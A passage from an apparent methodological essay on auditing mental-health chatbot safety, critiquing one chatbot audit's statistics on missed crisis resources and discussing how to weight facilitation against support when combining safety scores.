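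The researchers then drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An automated judge read each one four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-injury. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had provided crisis resources. The other three users, all of whom had mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent, got neither a banner nor resources from Ash.

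| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.015% |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues highlight the middle figure. The last figure is more informative about Ash itself because it measures how often the chatbot failed when the classifier had already failed.

The audit could also have missed cases that the judge never flagged. To check, clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found six involving suicide risk or self-injury, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged the same six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2 per cent. The researchers used the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.50 per cent of all conversations.

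That limit is correct but easy to misread, because Ash had an opportunity to fail in only six of the 600 conversations, the ones with users at risk. The rule of three doesn't work for so small a sample, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39 per cent for these users. The wider audit suggests that the true figure is far lower, but that estimate depends on the judge, whose sensitivity the researchers estimated from the same six cases.

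The study also covers only one product and users who agreed to share their data, and four of the six researchers work for the company that makes the product. The researchers tested the model without its classifier and banner and counted harmful content, but they audited the whole product and counted missing crisis resources. A conversation in which Ash wrote a farewell note and gave a helpline number would have passed the audit. The study therefore doesn't provide a facilitation rate or show that the test sets exaggerated the danger.

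The audit does show what real conversations can add. One user referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which Ash interpreted correctly but the classifier missed. A tester writing profiles would be unlikely to think of such a code. In one of the three failures, the user wrote that the urge to self-injure had gone away after talking to Ash. The audit was right to count the missing resources, but the researchers could also have recorded this help if they had included an entry for support offered.

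### Whether to combine the entries into one score

People who choose between chatbots want a single score. A school or a health service can't easily compare products on five entries across four kinds of request, and a developer has to decide which of two versions to release. If testers don't combine the entries, readers will judge by whichever one they notice first, and companies can advertise their best one. A published formula for combining the entries at least lets others criticize the weights.

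The choice of weights can determine which chatbot scores higher. Suppose one chatbot facilitates self-harm in 10 per cent of conversations with users at risk and offers support in 95 per cent, while another facilitates it in 2 per cent and offers support in 70 per cent. If avoiding facilitation and offering support count equally, the first scores 92.5 and the second 84. If avoiding facilitation counts four times as much, the first scores 91 and the second 92.4. Nobody has the evidence about outcomes needed to set the right weights, and the psychiatrists' disagreement suggests that experts would choose different ones.

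In SAFE-Teen, an overall improvement hid a serious failure that persisted. Mock and colleagues gave the chatbots a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager and set out safety principles. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent.

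A single score is harder to justify for research and development, where people need to know what to fix. Buyers could reasonably compromise by setting a limit on facilitation that no amount of support can offset, and combining only the other entries. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, does something similar by reporting breaches of a minimum safety standard separately. Human raters found breaches in 13 of 360 cases, or 3.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 6.1 per cent.

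Testers should apply a limit on the facilitation rate to the top of the confidence interval, not to the observed rate, or a chatbot could pass simply because the test was small. To show that the rate is below 2 per cent, they would need to test the chatbot with at least 150 different simulated users and find no facilitation.
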